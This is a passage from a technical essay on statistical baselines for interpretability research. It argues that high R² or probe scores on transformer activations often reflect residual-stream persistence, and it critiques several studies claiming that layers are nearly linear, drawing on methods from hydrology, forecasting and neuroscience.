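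A high R² on the state is still not evidence of mechanism, because copying gets the same credit for content that no later layer uses as it does for the pointer. The relevant test is whether changing the carried content changes later computation. Csordás and colleagues measure this by skipping a layer and dividing the resulting change in each later layer's update by that update's normal length. Skipping a layer that writes such a pointer might barely alter the updates of the layers that carry it, but should alter the update of the layer that uses it.

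## Baselines that measure fit beyond persistence

Because copying alone can give a high R², a fair test of a fitted map needs a stronger baseline than the mean. A skill score allows for any baseline:

skill = 1 − (model's squared error) / (baseline's squared error).

With the mean as the baseline, skill is simply R², and other skill scores read the same way: 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative value means worse. For any other baseline, skill follows from the two R² values:

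skill = (R² of model − R² of baseline) / (1 − R² of baseline).

Skill over a plain copy equals the R² on the update when updates average zero.

### "No change" as a forecast

Weather forecasters have long needed to measure accuracy beyond persistence, because tomorrow's weather tends to resemble today's. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, an Australian guide, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast such as random chance or persistence. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, starts from the principle that the reference should be the most accurate naive forecast. Forecasters normally used either the long-run average or persistence as the reference, but a weighted mix of the two is more accurate than either.

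If a series has constant variance and successive values have a correlation of φ, copying the last value gives an R² of 2φ − 1, while the best mix of the last value and the average gives φ². At φ = 0.6, these are 0.20 and 0.36. A forecast with an R² of 0.36 would therefore do better than both the average and persistence, but only match the mix.

Hydrologists call R² the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency when they score predictions of river flow. In 1980 Kitanidis and Bras introduced the coefficient of persistence, which measures a model's skill over repeating the last observed flow. *On the criteria of model performance evaluation for real-time flood forecasting* (Cheng, Lien and colleagues, 2016) shows that a model with a high efficiency can still predict worse than persistence. If successive flows have a correlation of 0.95, repeating the last flow has an R² of 0.90, so a model with an R² of 0.88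 has a skill of −0.2. That model would rate as very good on a scale that Cheng and colleagues quote. Of the 24 studies in their survey, 16 reported the efficiency and eight reported the coefficient of persistence.

The best baseline depends on what makes the target predictable. Schaefli and Gupta (2007), in *Do Nash values have value?*, give the example of three Alpine rivers with a strong yearly cycle. Using each calendar day's average flow as the prediction gave an R² of 0.72 to 0.84, compared with 0.90 to 0.94 for a detailed model. For rivers fed mainly by rain, they used delayed and smoothed rainfall as the baseline. In three cases where the models had an R² of 0.87, their skill over this baseline was 0.56, 0.72 and 0.85. The two lower values came from the same river in different years.

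Hyndman and Koehler (2005) proposed the mean absolute scaled error in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. It divides a forecast's average absolute error by the average absolute error of a "no change" forecast on the data used for fitting, so a value below 1 means the forecast had the smaller average error. Because it doesn't square the errors, a few extreme values affect it less than they affect squared-error measures, which would be useful for activations with outlier dimensions.

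### A ladder of baselines for activations

Several simple predictions of a layer's output are possible, and each accounts for more than plain persistence in its own way. Here is an invented layer whose input has four independent entries, each symmetric around zero, with variances of 90, 8, 1 and 1. The layer does four things:

- It multiplies the first entry by 1.2.
- It halves the second entry.
- It adds half of the old second entry to the third.
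- It adds 1 to the fourth entry if the old second and third entries have the same sign, and subtracts 1 otherwise.

The first entry depends only on which token it is, and the other three only on the context. The best linear map from input to output has an R² of 0.993. The last column shows its skill over each simpler prediction:

| Baseline | Squared error per token | R² | Skill of the best linear map |
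|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 136.6 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Plain copy | 8.6 | 0.937 | 0.88 |
| Token embedding alone | 7.0 | 0.949 | 0.86 |
| Scaled copy | 6.6 | 0.951 | 0.85 |
| Per-coordinate copy | 3.0 | 0.978 | 0.67 |
| Per-coordinate copy plus rank-one map | 1.0 | 0.993 | 0 |

A model can beat a plain copy of the input by capturing growth alone, but it must capture more than uniform growth to beat a scaled copy (here the input times 1.14).

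The embedding baseline predicts the output from the token's identity alone. It beats the plain copy here, even though the copy has access to the layer's full input. In a real model, a researcher can strengthen this baseline by using the average output for each token in the vocabulary. Beating it shows that a prediction uses the context, but the context could have entered the state many layers earlier.

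A per-coordinate copy gives each entry its own multiplier and constant, so it accounts for entries that grow or shrink at different rates. A model that beats it uses a relationship between entries. That relationship may still be simple, because a layer that only halves the state along one direction also mixes entries if that direction isn't aligned with a coordinate axis.

A linear map of matched rank tests claims about how many directions a layer uses. In the example, the best linear map has 16 coefficients, but adding a rank-one map, which reads one direction and writes to one direction, to the per-coordinate copy does equally well. The limit on rank should apply only to this added part, since a low-rank map can't copy the whole state. A proposed nonlinear mechanism that uses k directions should beat the best rank-k addition on fresh text. The sign rule for the fourth entry does so here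 by removing all the remaining error. Its skill over the best linear map is 1, although R² rises only from 0.993 to 1.

Another kind of baseline repeats the whole analysis on the same texts with an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights. If the skill over copying is similar, the result doesn't depend on training. Gahtan and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that OLMo-2-7B had almost the same effective depth before and after training. A difference is harder to interpret, because training also changes the size of the updates, which is enough to change R². Even an untrained layer computes a function of its input, so a good fit to it can correctly describe that function.

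### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from an activation. Like predicting the mean, always guessing the most common label is a weak baseline. A probe could beat it by memorising which words go with which labels. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. They define the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

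They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, using 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could have achieved its score mostly by memorising words. Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6 per cent) but more selective (31.4), possibly because the word is harder to identify from that layer.

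However, accuracy on random labels depends on more than the probe's capacity, because a probe can learn them only if the activation identifies the word. In a residual network the embedding persists in the state, so this accuracy partly measures persistence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48 per cent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone.

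High selectivity can be misleading when the real labels persist along the text and the control labels don't. A document's topic, for example, is the same at every token, while control labels, assigned to each word at random, vary from token to token. If tokens from one document appear in both the training and test data, a probe can predict the topic by recognising the document. Recognising the document doesn't help on the control task, so selectivity would be high even if the probe had learned nothing about topics in general. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property, which is too strong in cases like this.

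A control task should therefore preserve any regularity the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC (the probability of ranking a successful state above an unsuccessful one) on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average difference, called selectivity, was about 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B. Position alone can't explain these differences, but another property that varies between states at the same position could.

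For numerical properties, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a skill score, defined as one minus the ratio of the probe's error to its error on shuffled labels. This baseline can be too weak, because a large probe fitted to shuffled labels may do worse on new data than guessing the mean. If the shuffled-label probe has twice the squared error of guessing the mean, a probe that only matches the mean scores 0.5.

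### What a later layer adds

Control tasks do not show whether a layer contributed a property or only passed it on from earlier layers. People usually test this by subtracting a probe's performance on an earlier layer from its performance on a later one, but the later layer may have gained some information and lost some. For example, most words have a usual part of speech. If a state encoded only the exceptions, a probe would do worse on it than on the embedding, even though the state contained something new.

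Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the baseline to both probes. Let B be the baseline activation, φ the later one, and Perf a probe's performance on test data. Square brackets mean that the two vectors are joined end to end. Then

conditional performance = Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0]).

The zeros fill the space that φ would occupy. With ELMo's word embedding as B, the ordinary difference for coarse parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits at layer 1 to 0.16 at layer 2, while the conditional measure fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. About half of the apparent loss was therefore of information already in the embedding. In RoBERTa, a transformer, part-of-speech information absent from the embedding also lasted into deeper layers than ordinary probing had suggested.

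The same formula works for neighbouring layers, with h(l) as B and h(l+1) as φ. Because h(l+1) is h(l) plus the update, a linear probe on both states can compute exactly what it could from h(l) and the update. The conditional measure therefore doesn't count copied information as a gain. In the invented layer above, let the property be whether the second and third entries have the same sign. A linear probe on the input does no better than chance (50 per cent). A probe on the output reaches about 84 per cent if the old fourth entry is normally distributed, since the layer has added 1 to that entry or subtracted 1 from it. A probe on both states can subtract the old fourth entry from the new one and is always right. The conditional gain is 50 points, while the ordinary difference between output and input accuracy is 34.

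A positive result still has several possible causes. Attention may have copied the property from another token, or an MLP may have made existing information readable by a linear probe. Whatever the cause, later layers may not use the property.

### Null distributions that keep persistence

Skill measures the size of an effect. To test whether a relationship could have arisen by chance, a researcher needs surrogate data, which keep the persistence of the real data but lack the relationship. Ordinary shuffling of time points destroys persistence and so produces false findings. The alternatives preserve different things:

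| Surrogate | What it keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk with matched steps | The size of each layer's update | Loses the correlations between updates |
| Block permutation | Persistence within each block | Leaves few blocks when persistence is long |
| Phase randomisation | The average autocorrelation | Misrepresents trends and sudden shifts |
| Session permutation | Everything within each document | Can't exclude causes that differ between documents |

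The random walk suits a single token followed through the layers. For each layer, the researcher draws a random direction, scales it to the length of the real update, and adds it to the running total. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often two entries of a random walk correlate as strongly as the real ones. A stricter version takes each layer's update from a different, randomly chosen token. This keeps the directions in which each layer tends to write, including any trend that all tokens share, but still removes the tendency of neighbouring updates to cancel.

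In block permutation, the researcher cuts one series into long blocks and shuffles their order. The blocks must be longer than the persistence. The slowest direction measured in Gemma-2-2B has autocorrelation that lasts for 492 tokens, so a 1,024-token document would have room for only two blocks.

Phase randomisation creates surrogate series by using the Fourier transform to split a series into waves, then shifting each wave by a random amount. For a vector of activations, each wave must shift equally in every entry, or the correlations between entries will disappear. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, found many false positives with this method on simulated neurons. The transform treats a series as a loop, so a series that starts low and ends high produces surrogates whose ends nearly meet. The surrogates also contain more fast variation than the original, which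 makes them worse predictors of a slow signal. Documents that change topic halfway through would probably cause the same problem.

Session permutation doesn't require a model of persistence. Neuroscientists pair the brain activity from one recording session with the behaviour from another. For language models, the researcher pairs one document's activations with another document's labels, after cutting both to the same length, and checks whether the correct pairing fits better than the wrong ones. Harris recommends at least five sessions, which allow 120 pairings, and researchers often have thousands of documents. If both series drift from the start of every document to the end, that drift can't produce a false finding, because the wrong pairings share it.

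When an experimenter generates the labels at random, Harris prefers to generate new label sequences, which he calls pseudosessions, by the same procedure and compare them with the original activations. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) extends randomisation tests to experiments in which the stimuli depend on the subject's earlier actions. A conversation with a language model has the same structure if each user message depends on the model's last reply.

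### How these controls changed findings in neuroscience

Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, tested about 40,000 neurons against the price of Bitcoin at the time of recording. The usual test found a significant correlation in 70.5 per cent of them. With a threshold obtained by shuffling the prices, 41.5 per cent were still significant. Comparing each neuron with prices from other dates, a form of session permutation, reduced this to 5.6 per cent, close to the 5 per cent expected by chance.

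*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) applied similar reasoning to a claim made in many studies, that neurons in the striatum (a region deep in the brain) represent action values. An action value is the reward an animal expects from an action. The standard method estimates the values of two actions from the animal's choices and rewards, then tests how each value relates to a neuron's activity. A neuron counts as an action-value neuron if its activity is significantly related to exactly one of the two values.

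Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing rates followed random walks unrelated to the task. The method classified 42 per cent of them as action-value neurons, when chance should give slightly less than 10 per cent. It classified the same share of simulated neurons that did encode an action value. They then paired real recordings with action values from unrelated simulations. The method classified 36 per cent of neurons in a monkey's motor cortex as action-value neurons, 23 per cent in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats and 43 per cent in the basal ganglia of rats, which include the striatum. Doubling the length of the simulated experiment did not help.

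They also reanalysed the basal ganglia recordings with session permutation. Using the action values from each neuron's own session, the standard method classified 32 per cent of the neurons as action-value neurons at the 1 per cent level. Only 3.6 per cent remained when a neuron had to correlate more strongly with those values than with values from other sessions. Chance would give about 2 per cent.

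In the simulations, the stricter test identified 29 per cent of the true action-value neurons, compared with 42 per cent for the standard method. That difference does not easily explain a drop from 32 to 3.6 per cent, though the simulations used a less strict significance level. The reanalysis is therefore good evidence that persistence produced most of the original result in those recordings, but it does not show that the striatum has no action-value neurons.

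Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by analysing their own recordings from rats. Session permutation, pseudosessions and phase randomisation each gave about 5 per cent false positives on their simulated neurons, which had no lasting trends. On the real recordings, session permutation reduced the number of action-value neurons but left more than chance would produce in several areas, including the striatum. They also argue that session permutation can be too strict, because the better option in their experiments switched sides about every 40 trials, so the action values in one session often resembled those in another. Documents written from a common template would cause the same problem, because the labels from one document would nearly fit another.

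*VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* provides more direct evidence by showing that stimulating dopamine neurons in mice was enough to create action-value signals in some striatal neurons.

Controls for persistence don't solve the problem when a label is correlated with something else that the activity represents. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons that encoded only the probability of choosing an action, in a model that never calculated action values. The standard method classified 38 per cent of them as action-value neurons. Session permutation would not reliably remove these false positives, because the relationship between the neurons' activity and the choice probability is real and specific to the session.

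### Splitting by document

Testing on held-out data doesn't solve the problem if the held-out data come from the same series. Harris simulated ten neurons over 200 trials and used them to predict an unrelated signal. He counted a false positive whenever the neurons improved on a prediction made without them:

| How the trials were split | Signal that switches in blocks | Smoothly drifting signal |
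|---|---|---|
| At random | 100% | 100% |
| Into continuous stretches | 54% | 92% |
| Training on earlier trials only | 1% | 61% |

For activations, it is safer to put each whole document in either the training set or the test set. A map that has learned only the peculiarities of the training documents will then predict poorly on the test set. Documents that share a template, an author or copied passages should go in the same set, or the test set will again contain near-duplicates of the training data.

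Even with a proper split, the average over all documents is too weak a baseline for predictions along a text. If 80 per cent of the variance lies between documents, a model that only predicts each document's average has an R² of 0.8. The average of the preceding tokens in the same document is a fairer baseline, much like the calendar-day average for rivers. Cheng and colleagues warn of a similar problem in hydrology, where a single score for a series of many floods joined together can hide poor forecasts of individual floods.

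A single skill score can also hide differences between directions. In the invented four-entry layer, the best linear map has an overall skill of 0.88 over copying, but its skill is 1 for each of the first three entries and 0 for the fourth, the only one that depends on a nonlinear rule. In a real model, the researcher can use the training documents to choose directions, such as those along which the updates vary most, and report the skill for each on the test documents. Choosing them after seeing the test scores would repeat the selection problem in Song and colleagues' search through 5,120 entries.

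Each skill score also needs an interval that treats the document as the unit. One method is the bootstrap, which draws whole documents at random with replacement, recalculates the skill, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The interval is the middle 95 per cent of the results. If copying has squared errors of 10, 10 and 80 on three documents and a model has 9, 9 and 40, the model's overall skill is 0.42, but it falls to 0.10 without the third document. An interval that treated thousands of tokens as independent could be very narrow around 0.42, while one calculated over documents would reflect how much the result depends on a single document.

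## Claims that one layer is a linear function of the one before

If a layer were linear, a single matrix would describe what it does to every input. Researchers could study that matrix directly, and engineers could replace the layer with one multiplication that takes little compute. Several papers conclude from high R² values that most transformer layers are nearly linear, but copying the layer's input unchanged can explain most of those values. The best-supported conclusions come from studies that compared a fitted linear map with copying, or that ran the network with the map in place of a layer.

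### The linearity score of 0.99

In 2024, Razzhigaev and colleagues tested a range of text-generating models, including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. Let X contain the states entering a layer, with one row per token, and let Y contain the states leaving it. They subtracted the average state from each matrix and divided by the matrix's Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With a tilde marking the results, their score is

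linearity score = 1 − min over A of ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖².

This score is R² in another form. Scaling X makes no difference, because A can compensate. Scaling Y divides the squared error by the target's squared deviations from its mean, as in R². The score pools all entries, measures error on the same tokens used to choose A, and involves no comparison with copying X.

Every model scored close to 1, and the paper's headline figure is 0.99. A layer that added only random noise, a tenth as long as the state, would get the same score. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that each layer added very little relative to the size of the residual stream, and offered this as a partial explanation of the high scores. When they subtracted each layer's input from its output and scored the difference, linearity dropped significantly. They concluded that the linearity was "not as straightforward as it is initially estimated",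 but later papers have mostly cited the 0.99 figure.

During pretraining, the score for states gradually fell, which could mean that updates became less linear or only that they became larger. During fine-tuning, the score for updates rose in all 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, by between 0.004 and 0.382. Copying can't explain that rise, because updates exclude the copied input, but a layer that stretched or shrank its input more than before could produce it.

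Razzhigaev and colleagues then trained small models with a penalty that pushed the states of neighbouring layers towards the same direction. The states became more alike, but the updates became less linear. The researchers suspect, but have not tested, that the models compensated with stronger nonlinear processing. Whatever the cause, a layer's states can become more persistent while its computation becomes harder to describe with a matrix.

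### Later uses of the score

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) adapted the score to single tokens by measuring how far each token's state at the next layer lies from the best linear prediction. They also measured how much context each token holds by training a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from that token's states. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns. In 13 models, tokens with more context tended to have smaller linear errors, with correlations from 0.05 in Llama-3 8B to 0.56 in Gemma-2-9B.

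This link has two simpler explanations. First, a token with small updates has a small linear error whatever the layers compute. Second, least squares fits common tokens best because they contribute most to the total error, and commas and determiners are among the most common tokens in English. Comparing tokens of the same type with equally large updates would help to rule out both.

*MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) applied the score to LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, two models that take images as well as text. It reported almost perfect linearity for both the 1,563 text tokens and the 21,964 image tokens collected from 16 science questions. Each state has 4,096 entries, so a linear map can fit 1,563 text tokens exactly, whatever the targets, if the source states are linearly independent. The text scores are therefore no evidence about the layers. For image tokens, overfitting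 would give a score of about 0.19 if the two layers were unrelated. The near-perfect image scores must then reflect a real relationship, but it could be mostly copying from one layer to the next.

They also defined a second score that was meant to exclude the residual connection. With T̃ for the normalised states, it is

1 − min over A of ‖T̃(l)A − (T̃(l+1) − T̃(l))‖².

But an unrestricted map makes the same errors whether it predicts the update or the next state, so the two scores, as printed, are always equal. Mussabayev and Mussabayev infer from the second score that the layers contribute surprisingly little to the stream, but that inference doesn't follow from the formula. To score the update, they would have had to divide the error by the variance of the update.

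### One linear map for all layers

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, treated depth as time and looked for one linear rule that would carry a state from any layer to the next. They drew on Koopman theory, which describes a nonlinear system by a linear operator that acts on functions of its state. They fitted a separate rank-100 matrix by least squares for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, using 100 questions per subject and all 36 layer transitions of Qwen2.5-3B.

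They regard a good fit by one shared matrix as stronger evidence than a good linear approximation around a single state. But the most obvious similarity among the 36 layers is that they all pass on their input, so a shared matrix can fit them well by copying that input.

Kayal and Dashti did test copying, though only on five subjects. They measured the length of the error relative to the length of the true next state, averaged over layers:

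| Prediction | Subjects | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | All 57 | 0.184 |
| Linear map | Five | 0.190 |
| Copying | The same five | 0.245 |

The fair comparison is between the linear map's error of 0.190 and copying's error of 0.245, a reduction of 22 per cent. In squared error, the skill over copying is 1 − (0.190/0.245)², or about 0.40. This is approximate because it squares the average errors instead of averaging the squared errors. The linear map therefore captures something that plain copying misses, though some of that could be growth of the state, which a scaled copy would also capture.

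Their headline R² of 0.91 is an average over layers of one minus the squared error. Squaring the average error of 0.184 would instead give 0.97. The two differ because the errors are very uneven:

| Transition | R² |
|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 |
| Layers 3 to 33 | about 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to 36 | 0.73 |

The four transitions with low scores account for about three-quarters of the total squared error. Kayal and Dashti conclude that the layers are nearly linear in the middle of the network and strongly nonlinear at the ends. They do not report the error from copying the previous layer's state in the middle layers, where copying is probably most accurate, so the 0.99 could be due almost entirely to persistence. Their R² also measures variation from zero instead of from the mean, so a large offset shared by all states would inflate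 it.

They cite Razzhigaev and colleagues' figure of 0.99 as independent support, but small updates between layers would produce both figures. They also found that a nonlinear method based on Gaussian kernels did worse than the linear map, with an error of 0.64 at its best setting. Simply copying the previous layer's state also gives a much lower error than the kernel method. The kernel method evidently failed to reproduce the part of the state that persists, so its poor result is not evidence that the layers are linear.

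Kayal and Dashti mainly propose using the map as a "fingerprint" of a subject, made from the map's most important eigenvectors. With 50 eigenvectors, the nearest fingerprint belonged to the same broad category of subject 72 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent by chance. They acknowledge that they did not compare this with a static description, such as the average state for each subject. Their results suggest that a static description might do as well. A fingerprint made from all 100 eigenvectors also scored 72 per cent, and it does not depend on which eigenvectors are most important. It is just the space into which the map sends the 100 leading directions of the states. If the map mostly copies its input, that is nearly the space the states already occupied.

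### Features carried between layers

Szablewski and Masiak (2025) argue in *Activation Transport Operators* that many features travel linearly from one layer to a later one, and persistence supports this claim. They fitted linear maps in Gemma 2 2B that predict the state at layer 10 or 20 from the state up to ten layers earlier. They then compared the true and predicted states along the directions of features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a state as a sum of a few active features, each with its own direction.

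Szablewski and Masiak's test is better than a pooled R² because they scored the maps on held-out tokens and gave each feature its own R², so a few huge entries can't dominate the result. Many features at layer 10 had an R² above 0.95 when the map started one or four layers earlier. Fewer did over longer distances, and fewer did at layer 20. However, these results apply to a selected group of features. Szablewski and Masiak kept about 5 per cent of the features, preferring those with a coherent meaning and a large effect on the output. They scored these only on tokens where they were active, and dropped any with an R² of −1 or less.

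They did not test whether copying the earlier state unchanged predicts the later one as well as the fitted map does. If it did, their case would be stronger, because that would show that the features stay in the same directions. A fitted map can also score well when no feature has been carried over. Suppose a layer writes a "France" feature in proportion to an existing "Paris" feature. A linear map can predict "France" perfectly from the earlier state, even though the layer has only just written it.

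Szablewski and Masiak also derived an upper limit on how well a map of a given rank can do. It uses canonical correlations. The first of these is the highest correlation between any direction in the earlier state and any direction in the later one, the next is the highest among directions uncorrelated with that pair, and so on. After rescaling the later state so that every direction has a variance of 1, the limit for a rank-r map is

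R² ceiling = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρᵣ²) / d,

where d is the number of entries in the state. With three entries and correlations of 1, 0.8 and 0.1, the ceiling is 0.33 for rank one and 0.55 for ranks two and three. Rescaling prevents outlier dimensions from dominating the score, but it does not remove copying. If updates are small in every direction, all the correlations are close to 1.

From the same correlations, they estimated that 2,198 of the 2,304 dimensions take part in linear transport between neighbouring layers, and 1,291 over ten layers. Their formula, (sum of ρ²)² / (sum of ρ⁴), measures how evenly the correlations are spread, regardless of their strength. If every correlation were 0.1, it would give 2,304 dimensions, even though a linear map could explain only 1 per cent of the variance.

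Finally, they put the predicted states back into the model and measured its perplexity on the text. Perplexity expresses the model's average uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely choices, so lower is better. Replacing the states at five of 256 positions raised perplexity only slightly. For maps spanning fewer than five layers, log-perplexity rose by less than 1.2 per cent of the increase caused by setting those states to zero. For maps spanning ten layers, it rose by 7.1 per cent of that increase.

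Zeroing is a very weak baseline. At all positions, it raised log-perplexity to 12.45, the natural logarithm of Gemma 2's vocabulary size (256,000), which is no better than guessing uniformly at random. Szablewski and Masiak report an increase of at most 13.5 per cent when they used the maps at every position. The unedited model's log-perplexity was only about 2.5, so if that percentage is also a share of the increase from zeroing, the maps raised perplexity almost fourfold. Inserting a copy of the earlier state would be a more informative comparison.

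*ReSAE* (2026) uses linear predictability for the opposite purpose. It fits a linear map with a constant between two layers, subtracts the prediction from the later state, and trains a sparse autoencoder on what remains, to isolate information that the later layer introduced. The subtraction removes copied content, but it also removes anything new that the intervening layers wrote as a linear function of the earlier state, such as the "France" feature in the example above.

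### Shortcuts to the final layer

Yom Din and colleagues found that their fitted matrices had a higher R² than copying on held-out sentences, throughout both GPT-2 and BERT. They also tested whether a predicted final state leads to the same word as the real one. In the 48-layer GPT-2, the fitted map matched the model's top choice over 20 percentage points more often than copying did at every layer up to the 44th. GPT-2 normalises the final state before choosing a word, which removes its length, so uniform growth of the state can't explain this gain.

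In GPT-2's early layers, the map matched the model's top choice 28 to 45 per cent of the time. Yom Din and colleagues take this as a sign that the model often reaches its prediction early. But an early state identifies the current word, and a linear map could use that to predict the word that usually follows. The BERT results avoid this problem because every prediction starts from the same mask symbol, which carries no information about the missing word. From layer 3 of BERT onwards, the map matched the final prediction in over 25 per cent of cases, while copying scored close to zero throughout the first ten layers. Some of those matches may come from predicting very common words, but context probably accounts for many of them.

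The maps also transferred to other text. Fitting them on Wikipedia and testing them on news, or the reverse, made almost no difference to BERT's precision and lowered GPT-2's by 5.5 to 8 per cent. When a 24-layer GPT-2 could stop early once its prediction was confident enough, the fitted map saved an average of 3.3 layers at 95 per cent precision, compared with 1.4 for copying. Yom Din and colleagues conclude that there is more linear structure than the residual connection alone can explain, but they do not settle why. Their evidence supports this conclusion, although a copy with a separate scale and constant for each entry might close part of the gap.

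Researchers were already using copying in this way under another name. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies a model's output matrix to an intermediate state to see which word the model would choose if it stopped there. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's real output as

output = Norm[h(l) + all later updates] × W,

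where Norm is the final normalisation and W the output matrix. The logit lens sets all the later updates to zero, so it treats the present state as a copy of the final one.

People sometimes justify the claim that one layer is a linear function of the one before by pointing out that the residual stream is a sum. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that by this reasoning every neural network would be linear. Even in a network without residual connections, the state is a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. Although an MLP block begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, the steps that follow are nonlinear. This argument doesn't settle whether an intermediate state is a good substitute for the final one, which is a question for experiment.

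How well the logit lens works depends on the model. Belrose and colleagues found that it gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top choice was often the word the model had just read. We would expect this if the states in those layers still mostly represented the current word.

The tuned lens, an alternative to the logit lens, replaces h(l) with A h(l) + b before the normalisation. Training fits A and b to match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. It starts with A as the identity and b as zero, so A changes only if that improves the match. The tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model tested. Part of the improvement may come from b, which can supply the average of the later updates without using anything specific to the token. Its perplexity also kept falling with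 depth, so the later layers contribute something that a linear map from an early state can't.

Besides measuring fit, Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They found the directions in the state that most affected the lens, then removed each one from the model's state by setting it to its average. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. This is good evidence that the lens uses information the model uses. It doesn't imply that the remaining layers are linear, because a nonlinear layer can depend on the same directions.

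### Putting a linear map in place of a layer

A more direct test is to replace a layer with a linear map and see how well the network still works. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer with Depth-Wise LSTM*, did this with a translation model that has six encoder layers, which read the source sentence, and six decoder layers, which write the translation. They replaced one layer at a time, training the new matrix on the translation data while the rest of the model stayed fixed. They repeated the test on a model whose layers are linked by an LSTM, a gated memory unit, instead of residual connections. The table gives the change in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations:

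| Layer replaced | Encoder, residual | Decoder, residual | Encoder, LSTM | Decoder, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4% | +0.3% | −3.2% | −0.4% |
| 2 | −1.6% | +0.3% | −6.4% | −0.8% |
| 3 | −1.7% | −0.3% | −4.6% | −0.7% |
| 4 | −1.7% | −0.1% | −3.5% | −1.3% |
| 5 | −1.5% | −2.1% | −1.9% | −5.6% |
| 6 | −1.1% | −4.1% | −2.0% | −30.1% |

The residual model lost little translation quality when a matrix replaced almost any single layer, so it didn't need that layer's nonlinear part. The replacement also removed the layer's attention, because the matrix acts on one token at a time. But Xu and colleagues trained the matrix to translate well rather than to imitate the layer, so the small losses don't show that the original layer was linear. They also didn't test deleting the layer, so the matrix may have done little more than pass on its input. The larger losses in the LSTM model are consistent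 with the idea that residual connections make individual layers easier to replace, although the two models differ in other ways.

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that removing a few of the layers with the highest linearity scores reduced the model's performance only slightly. Replacing those layers with linear maps trained to imitate them raised perplexity less than removing them did. This is separate evidence from the 0.99, because removing a layer passes its input on unchanged, which is what the copy baseline assumes. The comparison isn't quite even, since the linear maps received extra training.

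*ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev and Ali, 2025) avoids that problem by estimating a single linear map from a small set of examples, without further training. It removed up to a quarter of a model while keeping about 90 per cent of its benchmark performance, and did better than other methods that need no training. But the percentage of raw performance kept can overstate how well the method works. If a model falls from 70 to 63 per cent on four-choice questions, it keeps 90 per cent of its score but only 84 per cent of its advantage over guessing.

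Whipp compared how linear each MLP block is with what it costs to replace the block with its best linear map:

| Block (counting from 0) | R² on what the block writes | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m, block 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| Pythia-160m, block 1 | 0.45 | 63 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, two blocks | 0.04 to 0.07 | 2.9 to 5.1 |

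The llama-160m model normally has a perplexity of about 41, so replacing a block that is 96 per cent linear nearly triples it. The remaining 4 per cent of the variance evidently matters a great deal to later layers, so a high R² doesn't show that a block is safe to replace. In TinyLlama, whose normal perplexity is 19.8, the linear map captures almost nothing of what the block writes, but the model still works fairly well because the rest of the stream is intact. A small rise in perplexity after a replacement therefore doesn't show that the block is linear.

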